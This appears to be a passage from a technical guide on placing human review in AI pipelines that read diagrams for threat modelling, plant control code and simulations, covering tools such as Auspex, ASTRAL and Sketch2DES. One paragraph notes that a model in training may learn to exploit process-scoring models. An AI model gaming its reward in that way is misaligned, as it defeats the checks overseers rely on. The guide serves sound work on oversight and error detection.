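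This argument applies well to threat models, since a company may not learn for years that its list omitted an important attack. It is weaker for control code, because engineers can test much of it before the plant starts. Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that training a whole system on its results can almost always improve its score on any one measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way have largely replaced systems built from separate, understandable parts.

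*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches in mathematics. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model. The researchers used these labels to train one model to score solutions, and trained another only on whether each final answer was right. Each scorer then chose the solution it rated best from 100 attempts at each question, using questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The scorer trained on steps chose a correct solution for 72.9% of the questions, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers.

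The training sets in that comparison differed, but judging the steps also worked better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both methods. One reason is that a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a check of the answer alone will mark it as correct. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues, which Lightman and colleagues cite, found that the two methods led to similar final performance on simpler school mathematics.

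More recent work is less one-sided. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained to score steps can be biased, and that a model in training may learn to exploit these scoring models. A trustworthy check of the final answer is harder to exploit, but it doesn't show which steps were useful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes systems that use feedback on both steps and final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training a model only to judge final answers can also make it better at checking steps.

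All this research concerns the training of models, so its percentages can't be used to predict how many errors a person will find in a reading. Its lesson for diagrams is that checking a step shows where a fault lies. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (2026) similarly argues that when a model goes straight from an image of a plant drawing to an answer, developers can't see how it read the drawing and can do little to improve the result except change the model.

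### Errors that an early check misses

GPT-4V's code for starting the butane cooling system began phases 1 and 2 at the same time. This was a programming error, so nobody could have found it by comparing the reading with the drawing. The researchers noticed it in the finished code, and the model corrected it when they pointed it out. In the study by Koziolek and colleagues, GPT-5 made two wrong connections and got 5 of 173 alarm settings wrong, even with reviewed text as its input.

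In long calculations, later errors may outnumber misreadings. For *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues (2026) collected 696 engineering problems with diagrams and used a language model to score eight stages of each solution out of 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer a leading model, averaged more than 5.4 on the early stages but only 2.74 on algebra. Part of this drop comes from the scoring method, which lowers the score of any stage that depends on a weak earlier one. For example, if the only earlier stage scored 5, a perfect calculation based on it also gets 5.

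An initial analysis by Wasiq and colleagues, using an older Gemini model, gives evidence for both early and late checks. Arithmetic mistakes were among the most common errors in all three subjects they examined. But misreading a diagram was moderately correlated with choosing the wrong equation, and in a few topics misreadings accounted for more than half of all errors. For networks of thermal resistances, which engineers use to calculate heat flow, the share was 57%.

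A late test can expose a misreading if it uses information that did not come from the reading. In the DEXPI example, an engineer could compare the code with a list of the plant's actual signals. The invented input would fail this comparison if the plant has no such signal. If the list doesn't show which signals are outputs, the output might pass because its tag belongs to a real device. A realistic simulation of the plant could also reveal the fault, because the pressure would not respond to the controller. For the web service, a security tester who examined the running system might find the backup store missing from the threat model.

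None of these studies directly compares early and late review. A fair comparison would give one group of reviewers the readings and another the finished outputs, with the same drawings and equal time, and count the errors each group missed. The time limit would matter because checking finished work can be slow. Koziolek and colleagues estimate that an engineer needs a median of 43 minutes to check the meaning of the control logic for one plant section. Without such a comparison, the strongest argument for checking early is the one about omissions, which follows from how the pipeline works. The DEXPI code shows that a misreading can survive in plausible output, but not how often a reviewer would miss it.

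## Deciding where in the pipeline a person checks

Many pipelines have several model steps between the diagram and the finished output, and a person could check the work after any of them. The main options are to check only the reading, check the result of every step, check only the finished output, or check when the software reports missing information. The table compares these options for a pipeline that turns a diagram into a threat model.

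| When a person checks | What the check can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| After the reading only | Omissions, inventions and reversed connections in the reading | Mistakes that later steps make |
| After every stage | Misreadings and later mistakes, near the point where they arise | Errors in texts that a hurried reviewer skims |
| At the end only | Impossible threats, wrong severity ratings, poor wording | Omissions that leave the rest of the output looking sound |
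| On request | Missing information that the model recognises as missing | Misreadings that leave no visible gap |

### After the reading only

A single check of the reading may be enough when the later steps add few errors. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (Monks, Harper and colleagues, 2026) describes Sketch2DES, a workflow that comes close to meeting this condition. It turns a diagram of service points and queues, such as the route of patients through a clinic, into a working simulation. A multimodal model writes a partly structured description of the diagram, and a further model step turns the description into JSON. Ordinary software then builds the simulation from the JSON by fixed rules.

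The fixed rules affect where a person should check. According to Monks and colleagues, a language model that writes simulation code directly can produce materially different programs in repeated runs on the same problem, so someone would have to inspect each one. The rules always produce the same simulation from the same JSON. If they contain a bug, a developer can fix it once for all future diagrams.

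The conversion to JSON is riskier because a model does it. Sketch2DES has the model review and revise its JSON, and software then checks the result against a schema, which specifies the required fields and the type of value in each. The schema check catches malformed data, but a misreading can still pass. Suppose a clinic's diagram shows 30% of patients going to the X-ray room and 70% going home, and the model swaps the two figures. They still add up to 100%, so only someone who looks at the diagram will notice the error.

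Monks and colleagues ran the workflow repeatedly on eight diagrams. They report high reliability at every stage, and the simulations' results were statistically indistinguishable from those of hand-coded models and mathematical calculations. They list the workflow's dependence on accurate visual interpretation as a limitation, which a check of the description would address. The results do not measure how well the workflow's users find errors.

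If more than one model step uses the image, the reviewer should check the last text that a model produces from it. In *Sketch2Simulation*, which converts drawings of chemical processes, one model writes a description and another builds JSON from both the description and the original diagram. The second model relies mainly on the diagram and uses the description as a guide, so it might not carry a correction made only to the description into the JSON. The JSON is therefore the better place for a human check.

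*Sketch2Simulation* relies on the model rather than a person at this stage. Its prompt instructs the first model to assess whether visible evidence in the diagram supports each element it has described. That may remove some invented elements, but it covers only elements already in the description and does little to make the model look for omitted ones.

### After every stage

Auspex, the threat modelling system that Crossman and colleagues built at JPMorgan Chase, runs many model steps after it reads the diagram, and any of them can introduce an error. Its interface lets users view and modify the output along the way.

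1. The model reads the uploaded diagram and writes an *architecture description*, which covers the components, how they relate to each other, the data flows and the security boundaries, among other things.
2. From that text it writes the *application details*, a shorter and more specific version.
3. From both texts it lists the *key features*, the aspects of the system that matter most for the analysis.
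4. From all three it lists the *in-scope components*, which the threat model has to cover.
5. It merges the four texts into a *solution description*.
6. The user picks a role for the model, such as network security analyst, and the model writes a list of threat scenarios from the solution description.
7. In response to separate prompts, the model assigns each scenario to STRIDE categories and to the security properties at stake (confidentiality, integrity and availability). The result is a *threat matrix*, a table with one row for each scenario.

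Only step 1 uses the image, so any errors in the architecture description carry into the later texts. A user who first notices a mistake in the list of key features has to correct the earlier texts too, or step 5 will merge the corrected list with two texts that still contain the error.

Checking every stage can catch errors that comparing the reading with the drawing can't. Suppose the architecture description correctly includes the external backup store, but in step 4 the model leaves it off the list of in-scope components. The threat matrix will then probably contain nothing about the backups. A reviewer who looks at the in-scope list can notice the omission and decide whether it makes sense. That decision depends on what the company wants the threat model to cover, which the drawing doesn't show.

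A reviewer who divides an hour evenly among seven outputs has less than nine minutes for the architecture description, which needs the closest comparison with the drawing. Much of the other material repeats that description in different words, and a reviewer who has read about the database three times is likely to skim the fourth mention. A team with limited time would do better to check the architecture description thoroughly, then the in-scope list, and spend little time on the outputs between them.

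### What the Auspex evaluation measured

Crossman and colleagues tested Auspex on eight real banking systems of average size and complexity for the bank. They used GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations old, and supplied only diagrams. Each system had its own expert, who had previously written a threat model for it by hand and now judged the one Auspex generated. The eight generated threat models had 28 to 35 scenarios each, 246 in total.

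The experts agreed that the scenarios were clear, and most agreed that Auspex improved threat modelling when combined with human expertise. But they judged 85 of the 246 scenarios (35%) to be false positives, meaning they were not actual threats or were not possible. When rating realism, the experts still chose "agree" for 16 of those 85, perhaps because an attack can be realistic in general while a particular system's defences rule it out. The main outlier was a system that served as a platform for other software, whereas the bank had designed Auspex mainly for single applications.

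These results don't show how accurately the model read the diagrams. A scenario can be false because the model invented a connection or because it proposed an impossible attack on a real one, and the experts' answers don't show which happened. To find out, the researchers would have had to compare each architecture description with its diagram. They also didn't measure the effect of users' edits, which would have required comparing threat models made with and without them.

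The evaluation also did not count missed threats. Crossman and colleagues could not use the experts' own threat models as an answer key because the experts' methods varied too much. A connection that the model omitted from the architecture description would therefore not have raised the count of false positives, and might have lowered it by leaving fewer threats to reject.

The experts could also correct the categories that Auspex had assigned to each scenario. Crossman and colleagues measured these corrections with the Hamming loss, the share of yes-or-no labels that differ between two sets:

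L = changed labels / (scenarios × categories)

One system had a STRIDE loss of 0.23. With six categories per scenario, that is between 39 and 48 changed labels, depending on how many scenarios the system had. Its loss on the three security properties was 0.03, or about three changes. The other seven systems had a loss of exactly zero on both measures, so seven experts left about 1,900 labels unchanged.

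Crossman and colleagues conclude that the experts saw little or no need to change the categories. The labels may have been good, and the experts were clearly willing to disagree with Auspex, since they rejected a third of its scenarios. But they had to say explicitly whether each scenario was a false positive, whereas they could accept a label by doing nothing. Some may have accepted the suggested categories after only a glance, which would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

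The expert who changed almost a quarter of the STRIDE labels may have been given unusually poor labels, or may have been more careful than the other experts. A second group of experts could settle the question by labelling the same scenarios without seeing the model's suggestions.

### At the end only

Some tools go from the diagram to the finished threats without stopping for a person to check. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, added threat modelling to its Security Agent as a public preview (AWS, 2026). According to AWS's *Create a threat model*, users can upload design documents, including images of diagrams, connect the system's source code, or do both. They then start a run, which they can follow or cancel, and get a list of threats and a system overview when it ends.

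The overview is a written reading of the diagram, with a table of components, descriptions of the data flows and trust boundaries, and the software's assumptions. AWS's *Review threats from a threat model* puts the overview before the threats in its instructions. A user who follows that order with the diagram at hand can therefore find an omission, even though the review comes at the end of the pipeline.

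Correcting the omission is harder. Users can edit a threat's wording, change its severity, dismiss it or add one of their own. If the overview is inaccurate, AWS advises refining the inputs, for example with more complete documents, and running the threat model again. That works well if the original documents were incomplete, but if the model misread a complete diagram, the user may have no better one to supply. They could still upload a text file that states the missed connection.

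A reviewer who sees a finished list of threats may be tempted to patch it rather than correct the input and run the model again. Suppose the overview leaves out the laptop's connection to the application server, and the reviewer adds one threat by hand, about a thief who uses the laptop to log in. Nobody has then considered whether someone could intercept or alter the traffic on that connection. A new run might cover those possibilities, but it would also produce a new overview, which the reviewer would have to compare with the diagram again.

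Source code can strengthen a review at the end of the pipeline. According to AWS, if users supply code, the tool can link a threat to the files that support it. A reviewer can then check the threat against evidence that didn't come from the diagram.

An earlier AWS tool, Threat Designer, adds an automatic search for gaps. *Accelerate threat modeling with generative AI* (2025), a post by AWS staff copied on the website of HKU SPACE, a Hong Kong college, describes how the tool lists the assets in an architecture diagram, then the data flows and trust boundaries, and finally the threats. By default, another component checks the list of threats for gaps and triggers more rounds until it rates the list as complete. Users can instead set the number of rounds, up to 15. A typical analysis takes 5 to 15 minutes, after which users can refine the threats or run the process again.

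More rounds can add threats that the model overlooked, but in HKU SPACE's presentation, the loop starts after the list of assets and data flows is finished. If that list lacks the backup store, 15 rounds will probably produce more threats to the same components. The gap analysis may then show good coverage of the listed components while missing part of the real system.

A tool can also make the final review harder to skip. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that writes assembly instructions from computer design files. Fixed rules and a model attach warning flags to individual instructions. A reviewer can then edit the text, reorder the steps, and resolve or add flags. The software blocks export of the document until someone has resolved every required flag.

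Such a gate ensures that someone deals with the flagged instructions, but the reviewer can still ignore the rest. It also works less well for omissions, since the software can't attach a flag to a missing instruction. For assembly instructions, a rule could compare the text with the design file's parts list and report any part missing from the text. A pipeline that starts from a picture of a diagram usually has no such list, unless the company keeps an inventory elsewhere.

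### On request

When ASTRAL, the security assessment tool built by Huang and colleagues, reports missing information, it directs the user back to its reading of the diagram. This reading, called an "architectural narration", covers possible attackers, key components, trust boundaries, data flows, technologies, important assets and the points where an attack could start, under fixed headings. Practitioners can improve the narration with follow-up prompts, such as telling the model to examine every text label closely and identify product names and versions.

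The next prompt is for a threat model and a list of missing or ambiguous details that, if clarified, would make the threats more precise. The list might include how users authenticate, which communication protocols the system uses or how the network is divided. The practitioner can supply these details, refine the narration and generate the threats again.

An entry may be on this list because the drawing lacks the information, in which case the practitioner has to ask someone who knows the system. Or the information may be in the drawing but not in the narration, in which case the model has misread the drawing. The practitioner has to look at the drawing to tell which, so each entry leads to a small check of the reading at a point where the model was missing information.

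Many misreadings leave no gap in the narration that would prompt a question from the model. If the narration connects the laptop to the gateway instead of the application server, the statement is still complete and plausible. The same is true of a reversed arrow. An omitted backup store may prompt a question from the model, as it might from an experienced analyst, but the omission of a less common component probably won't.

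The model's list of missing information will seldom be empty. Data flow diagrams rarely show firewall rules or software versions, so the model can list them as missing even after a perfect reading. Even an empty list would not show that the reading is correct. A team that opens the drawing only when the software reports a gap will spend much of its time on details the drawing never contained, while plausible misreadings go unchecked.

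A further risk arises when a tool fills the gaps in a diagram itself. In the prompt for the narration, Huang and colleagues tell the model, "Do not infer or guess beyond what is visibly present." Elsewhere they describe how ASTRAL infers missing components by comparing partial diagrams with standard industrial designs, and they credit it with supplying information that the diagrams lacked. That description is hard to reconcile with the instruction. The prompt itself is also not fully consistent, since they use it to ask for attackers that the diagram only implies.

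One of their cases, a heating system in Ukraine that attackers disrupted with malware called FrostyGoop, shows why this matters to a reviewer. The attack left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for two days. The available data flow diagram, based on public reports, was incomplete and did not show how the control equipment authenticated its users. Huang and colleagues report that ASTRAL reconstructed authentication flows across five trust boundaries. The flows run from client to API (a software interface) to database to processing to export, a chain that looks more like a web application than a heating plant.

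If these flows were in the narration, they were invented, though they might be useful guesses, and a reviewer with the diagram could have marked them. If a later step added them, a reviewer who checked only the narration would have missed them. A tool that fills gaps should therefore mark each item it infers, so that the reviewer can confirm it with the system's owner instead of searching for it in the drawing.

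### What the ASTRAL tests measured

Huang and colleagues ran an ablation study, removing or changing one part of the system at a time to see what it contributed. The three cases were the heating system, a network of medical sensors and records, and a solar power installation. For each case, they ran the full version and four variants ten times apiece, using Mistral Medium 3.1.

One variant received text but no diagram. Another had no guardrails, the prompt rules that forbid guessing and set the answer's format. The last two changed the sampling settings, which control how the model picks its next word. A high temperature makes its choices more random, and a low top-p restricts it to the most probable words.

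Each cell of the table shows the average number of valid trust boundaries and then a coherence score from 1 to 5.

| Version | Heating system | Medical system | Solar installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5.10 / 4.85 | 4.80 / 4.84 | 6.50 / 4.73 |
| Text only | 3.90 / 4.58 | 4.10 / 4.69 | 3.70 / 4.58 |
| No guardrails | 4.00 / 4.89 | 4.30 / 4.89 | 4.70 / 4.81 |
| High temperature | 7.50 / 4.64 | 7.90 / 4.82 | 6.70 / 4.74 |
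| Low top-p | 6.70 / 4.75 | 8.60 / 4.83 | 5.40 / 4.00 |

The researchers had no correct list of trust boundaries for any of the diagrams. They counted a boundary as valid if it respected the documented protocols and the separation between parts of the system, so a higher count isn't necessarily better. In the medical case, the average count rose from 4.80 to 8.60 with a low top-p for the same diagram. The full version may have missed nearly half of the boundaries, or the low top-p variant may have invented several. A person with the diagram could find out which happened, but it can't be determined from the study's measures.

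Huang and colleagues suggest that randomness helped the model find more boundaries. That could explain the gains at high temperature, but a low top-p, which makes the output less random, also raised the count in two of the three cases.

The number of boundaries also varied between runs of the full version, with a standard deviation of 1.29 to 1.65, even though the prompts and the diagram stayed the same and the temperature was low. A reviewer who has approved one narration therefore can't assume the next run will produce an equally good one. This is a problem for any tool that makes users correct the reading by running the model again.

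Another language model scored the outputs for coherence, and in all three cases it rated those produced without guardrails slightly higher than those from the full version. Yet the outputs without guardrails never led to a usable attack model. A reviewer who judges a reading by how clear and logical it sounds could make the same mistake, so reviewers have to check the components and connections one by one.

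The study's text reports that removing the guardrails reduced the number of valid boundaries in the heating case by 11.6%, but the average fell from 5.10 to 4.00, which is a 21.6% reduction. The percentages for the other two cases match their averages, so 11.6% is probably a typing error.

Huang and colleagues also surveyed 14 experienced security practitioners from the first author's professional network, six of them heads of information security. Each saw a demonstration and then had access to the tool. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated usefulness highest of the four measures, with an average of 4.64, and trustworthiness and reliability lowest, with 4.00. As the researchers acknowledge, these ratings are perceptions, and the survey did not measure how accurate or complete the narrations were. The researchers also did not record how participants used the tool, so it is unknown how many sent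 follow-up prompts or acted on the list of missing information.

Several participants asked for more human control, and one wanted to adjust a threat's impact or exploitability after seeing the results. These judgements depend on the company's defences and on what an attack would cost it, so a person can't make them from the diagram alone. They belong at the end of the pipeline, even when someone has already checked the model's reading of the diagram.

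### Combining the checks

A simple calculation shows how an early check and a final check divide the work. Let R be the number of misreadings and N the number of new errors that later steps make. An early check finds a share a of the misreadings. A final check finds a share b of the misreadings that remain and a share c of the new errors. The number of errors left is then:

R(1 − a)(1 − b) + N(1 − c)

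Without an early check, a is zero, and without a final check, b and c are zero. The next table uses invented shares of a = 0.7, b = 0.2 and c = 0.7, with b set low because omissions are hard to spot in finished output.

| Checks | Errors left if R = 10 and N = 4 | Errors left if R = 2 and N = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 12 |
| After the reading only | 7 | 10.6 |
| At the end only | 9.2 | 4.6 |
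| Both | 3.6 | 3.5 |

The early check removes more errors when there are many misreadings, while the final check removes more when there are few misreadings and a long chain of later model steps. The second case will become more common if models' reading improves faster than the later steps. The formula counts every error once, so it understates the value of the early check where one misreading causes several faults. It also assumes the reviewer has enough time for both checks. If the same hour has to cover both, all three shares will probably fall.

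Published research offers little help in replacing these invented shares with real ones. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering Diagrams* covers 64 studies but lists only seven that used just images of diagrams as input. It cites four studies for workflows that require human participation, and three of those are about teaching students.

In a pipeline like Auspex, where several model steps follow the reading, it is reasonable to require a full check of the architecture description and a shorter one of the finished threats. Between the two, a person needs to look only at steps that involve a choice, such as which components are in scope. A list of missing information is useful for questions to the system's owner, but whether anyone opens the drawing shouldn't depend on it. In a pipeline like Sketch2DES, where the last step follows fixed rules, the reviewer can spend more time on the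 description and the JSON.

Whatever the arrangement, the software should save the approved reading and use that copy for the later steps. If it sends the image to the language model again whenever someone wants a new threat model, it creates a new reading that nobody has checked.

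## Choosing a form of the reading that can be checked

The form in which software saves a reading affects how easily a person can check it. A reading can be prose, a table, a structured data file or diagram code, and software can also turn it into a new drawing or labels over the original diagram. Reviewers and the programs that later use the reading need different forms, so it usually makes sense to store it once as structured data and generate the other forms from that.

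### One drawing in three forms

As prose under fixed headings, the kind of text that ASTRAL produces, a reading of the web service might look like this:

> The components are a browser, a gateway, an application server, a database, an administrator's laptop and an external backup store. The gateway, application server and database are inside the trust boundary. The browser sends requests to the gateway, which forwards them to the application server. The server uses the database, and administrators can reach it from a laptop. Backups go to an external store.

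The text is easy to read but vague about the connections. "Uses the database" doesn't show which way the connection runs, the "it" in "reach it" could be the server or the database, and the last sentence leaves out where the backups come from. A reviewer could approve all three statements without noticing that they fit several different drawings.

A table with one row for each component removes that vagueness:

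| Component | Inside the trust boundary? | Receives from | Sends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | No | None | Gateway |
| Gateway | Yes | Browser | Application server |
| Application server | Yes | Gateway, administrator's laptop | Database |
| Database | Yes | Application server | External backup store |
| Administrator's laptop | No | None | Application server |
| External backup store | No | Database | None |

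The word "None" is useful because it turns some omissions into false statements. If the model omits the laptop's connection, the laptop's row has "None" in both columns, and a reviewer is likely to wonder why the diagram includes an unconnected laptop. "None" doesn't help when the model misses a component completely, because that component has no row.

Mermaid, the notation for writing diagrams as text, gives a shorter version:

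```
flowchart LR
  subgraph TrustBoundary
    Gateway
    AppServer
    Database
  end
  Browser --> Gateway
  Gateway --> AppServer
  AppServer --> Database
  Laptop --> AppServer
  Database --> BackupStore
```

Mermaid creates a component the first time its name appears, so deleting the line for the laptop's connection also removes the laptop. Listing every component on its own line first keeps the laptop in the redrawn diagram as a box with no arrows.

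### How the forms compare

| Form | What it tends to lose | How an omission appears | Who can read it | Can later steps use it unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose under fixed headings | Direction, exact endpoints | A sentence that isn't there | Almost anyone | Language models can, ordinary software can't |
| Table | Layout, routes of lines | A missing row, or "None" | Anyone who knows the system | Yes, if the columns are fixed |
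| JSON | Anything without a field | A missing entry in a long file | Mostly programmers | Yes |
| DEXPI file | Little | A missing entry among much technical detail | Specialists | Yes, in software that supports the standard |
| Mermaid or PlantUML | Positions, most technical data | A missing line of code | People with a little practice | Yes |
| Redrawn diagram | Original layout, unless the reading stores positions | A missing box or arrow | Anyone who can read the original | No, they need the data behind it |
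| Labels over the original | Legibility in crowded areas | An unmarked symbol or line | Anyone who can read the original | No, they need the data behind them |

A prose reading can score well and still contain errors. In *Assisting Stakeholders in Class Diagram Interpretation with LLMs*, Mannari, Turchi and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 summarise three diagrams of farming systems for readers without technical training. Two raters scored the 18 summaries between 4 and 5 out of 5 on every criterion, including correctness and completeness. But they also noted added material, some omissions and a few invented details, such as calibration work that the diagrams don't mention.

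A table helps only if it has a place for the connections. In a second test, Mannari and colleagues asked for a table with a 20-to-30-word description of each component. GPT-4.1 listed every component, but its descriptions covered only about 30% to 71% of the connections, depending on the diagram and file format. The prompt asked for each component's role and operations, with no separate column for connections, so a reviewer could not easily see which were missing.

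DEXPI's file format for plant data can hold equipment, pipes, instruments and their specifications, but *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* points out that the format's XML is meant for design software and is hard for engineers to inspect. In an earlier study by the same group, one simple page took more than 150,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. A reviewer therefore needs a table or drawing made from the file.

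Diagram code is a reasonable compromise for software diagrams. Nadeem and colleagues chose Mermaid for their test set because people can read and edit it, it covers many types of diagram, and a compiler can turn it back into a picture. PlantUML is a similar language and, despite its name, is unrelated to industrial plants.

A diagram redrawn from the model's reading is hard to compare with the original because the compiler chooses its own layout. The backup store might be at the top right of the original and the bottom left of the copy, so the reviewer has to match the boxes by name before comparing any arrows. Nadeem and colleagues checked the code for their 545 hand-drawn diagrams by making this comparison, often over several rounds, and describe the work as very time-consuming and prone to oversights.

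Placing labels over the original diagram saves the reviewer from matching the reading to it. If the software colours every symbol and line in the reading, whatever stays black is a possible omission. This depends on accurate positions, which models don't always supply. In Mannari and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 mostly scored 4 or more out of 5 for placing components, but the raters saw overlaps and small shifts in crowded areas. On a dense plant drawing, a small shift could put a pump's label on the pump next to it.

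### Tying each statement to a place

A reviewer who reads "P-103 → T-201" has to find both tags on the sheet before checking the line between them. The reading can save that search by recording where each item is. In JSON, an entry for the laptop's connection might look like this, with positions measured in pixels:

```
{
  "id": "c4",
  "from": "laptop",
  "to": "application-server",
  "start": {"x": 412, "y": 630},
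  "end": {"x": 655, "y": 340},
  "basis": "seen"
}
```

A review screen can highlight a line in the diagram when someone selects its entry in the reading. *SciFlow-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that shows the original figure beside an editable graph. Each component has an identifier, a description and a bounding box, which is a rectangle around its position in the figure. Identifiers stay the same during editing, and new connections get new identifiers and a mark showing that a person added them, so anyone can later see which parts came from the model.

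Two endpoints aren't enough to check the reading of a long or crossing line. If the model switched lines at a crossing, both endpoints will still be real components, and the error will be somewhere between them. If the reading also records the points where the line turns or crosses another, the software can show the whole route the model reported.

Positions also help reviewers catch invented items, since they can look at the given spot and see that nothing is there. Positions help less with omissions, which have no entry to select. To help reviewers find those, the software needs to show the parts of the drawing that no entry covers.

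The reading should also include the drawing's revision number. Otherwise, someone may check it against a newer sheet on which the symbols have moved.

### Marking what is seen, inferred or unknown

Models often add useful guesses to what they read, and the guesses look the same as the rest unless the model labels them. The most accurate method that Zhu and colleagues tested is an extreme case, because its second step inferred every connection without the drawing. A reviewer who received only the finished graph might assume that the model had traced the pipes.

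Some tools have an option to add guesses to the reading. JJ (yuasa)'s *Trying LLM-Based Threat Modeling* demonstrates Threat Thinker, which finds threats in architecture diagrams. One setting makes the model infer details that the diagram doesn't contain and use them in its analysis. If the model guesses that a connection uses encryption, for example, a reviewer can't check that guess against the diagram.

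A third label, "unknown", is for things that are visible but unclear, such as a line that runs off the sheet, an illegible tag or a dashed arrow with no legend. Zhang and colleagues told the people checking their graphs to leave out any connection the figure did not clearly show. That is sensible for a test set, but in a threat model it could hide a real route for an attacker, so the reading should keep the connection and state which part is uncertain.

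The model usually assigns these labels itself, and it may label an assumed detail as "seen". Software can reduce this risk by requiring a position in the diagram for every item marked "seen", but the reviewer still has to look at that position. The labels describe where an item came from, not how confident the model is about it.

### Giving later steps only the approved reading

A later step that still receives the image can undo a correction, as with the x-ray classifier. Newer research shows how a model might combine a corrected text with an image it misreads.

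Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, collected 2,765 questions for which a text and an image supported different answers. A passage might describe a grey sky, for example, while the photograph showed a blue one. The researchers blurred the images and replaced words in the texts to see how four openly available models reacted. They found that a simple sum predicted the models' preferences well:

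s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π

Here e_T and e_V measure how strongly the text and the image favour the text's answer, β_T and β_V are the weights the model gives to the two sources, and π is its preference before it has either. A positive total means the model prefers the text's answer, and a negative total means it prefers the image's. The researchers tested the formula on combinations of blur and altered text that they hadn't used to fit it. It explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three of the models and 69% for the fourth.

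Suppose the corrected reading connects the laptop to the application server, but the model still reads the image as showing a connection to the gateway. With invented values of 2 for the text and −3 for the image, both weights at 1, and no prior preference, the total is −1. This gives the correction a probability of 1 / (1 + e¹), or about 27%, so the model would probably still use the wrong connection even though a person had corrected it.

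It is hard to predict whether a model will follow the image or the text when they conflict. With clean inputs, one of the models that Barua and colleagues tested tended to follow the image for questions about documents and the text for photographs of real-world scenes. After a slight blur, it tended to follow the text for documents instead. *Words or Vision* (2025) reports a strong general tendency to follow the text even when it is wrong, which would make models more likely to follow a written correction. But *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) found that every model it tested became less accurate at reporting one source when the other contradicted it.

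Telling the model to follow the approved text might solve much of the problem, but leaving out the image is more reliable. If a later step needs something that only the drawing shows, such as the distance between two vessels, that detail should be added to the reading and go through the same review. Each output should also include the version number of the reading it is based on, so that the software can flag old outputs after a correction.

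### Checks that software can run first

Software can find some errors before a person opens the drawing. The simplest check is format validation, in which a program confirms that the file follows its schema, that no two components share an identifier and that both ends of every connection are in the list of components. Mermaid's compiler does some of these checks, but if the model once writes "AppServr" instead of "AppServer", Mermaid creates a new component with that name and reports no error. A check against a separate component list would find the misspelling.

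Domain rules test whether the graph makes sense for its type of system. Zhu and colleagues give examples from plant design: a pump needs a suction and a discharge connection, vessels connect through nozzles, and instruments connect through signal lines instead of process pipes. If a pump has no inlet in the reading, the model probably missed a line. The pipe could also come from another sheet, so the reading should treat the symbols for off-sheet connections as components.

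*Rule-based autocorrection of Piping and Instrumentation Diagrams (P&IDs) on graphs* presents 33 rules for finding faults in these diagrams and tests five of them on a demonstration drawing with 33 components and 36 connections. One rule detects a pump with no check valve on its discharge line. The software took 0.016 seconds to find every fault that the five rules described. It did not detect that the vessel and heat exchangers also lacked isolation valves, because none of the five rules covered that.

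The software then added the missing parts to the graph. That may improve a design, but it would make a reading include parts that the drawing doesn't show. Software that checks readings should therefore report a broken rule without changing the graph. It also helps to separate rules about what a drawing must contain from rules about good design. A pump without an inlet is probably a misreading, but the researchers class the check valve only as a suggestion, so a correct reading may well lack one.

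Connectivity checks test the graph as a whole. Counting separate groups catches more errors than only finding components with no connections. For example, if the model misses the arrow from the gateway to the application server, every component still has at least one connection, but the graph has split into two groups, with the browser and gateway in one and everything else in the other. In a diagram of a plant with many loops, the graph often stays in one piece when the model misses one pipe, so the check doesn't catch the error.

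A reading that connects the laptop to the gateway instead of the application server passes all of these tests, because the file is valid, both components exist, the graph is still connected, and many real systems are built that way.

### Rules compared with a model's judgement

A team could skip the rules and ask a model whether the diagram looks right. In *DiagramIR*, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on geometry diagrams that an AI assistant had drawn for mathematics teachers. The diagrams were written in TikZ, a language for drawing pictures with code. In the rule-based version, a language model translated the code into a structured list of shapes, lines, labels and coordinates, and ordinary software then checked the list.

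The rules are simple enough to inspect. To check labelled lengths, for instance, the software compares two sides with measured lengths m₁ and m₂ and labels v₁ and v₂. It reports an error if m₁v₂ and m₂v₁ differ by more than a set tolerance, so a side labelled 6 should be about twice as long as one labelled 3. Other rules flag labels too far from any shape, overlapping text and parts that extend beyond the page.

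The researchers compared the results with human ratings of 386 diagrams, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here, p_o is the observed share of matching judgements, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the comparison below, the model acting as judge had both the code and the image.

| Model | Translation followed by rules | Model as judge |
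|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.562 | 0.399 |
| GPT-5 | 0.555 | 0.498 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.527 | 0.465 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.483 | 0.388 |

The rules agreed with people better than the judge did for all four models, but not for every kind of error. With GPT-5, the rules were better at finding parts outside the frame (0.604 against 0.390) and bad overlaps (0.608 against 0.315). The judge was better at checking whether angles matched their labels (0.795 against 0.644) and whether lengths were in proportion (0.673 against 0.429). Rules also made small models more competitive. GPT-4.1 Mini with rules came close to GPT-5 as a judge, at about a tenth of the cost.

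Even so, the rules missed many errors. For the six criteria in the published breakdown, the GPT-5 version missed 101 of the 247 faults that people found and reported 105 that people had not. It missed 29 of the 40 diagrams with labels attached to the wrong element, a serious fault in engineering drawings. The paper's totals are higher, at 123 missed faults out of 275 and 185 false alarms, apparently because they include two criteria that the breakdown leaves out.

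Kumar and colleagues started from code, so their results don't cover mistakes in reading an image. Their rules also test whether a picture is well drawn, while a reviewer of readings wants to know whether a text matches a picture. The useful part of the design is that the model only translates, and each failure the rules find comes with a specific reason that a person can look up. As the researchers acknowledge, errors in the translation remain, and the software can apply its rules correctly to a faulty list.

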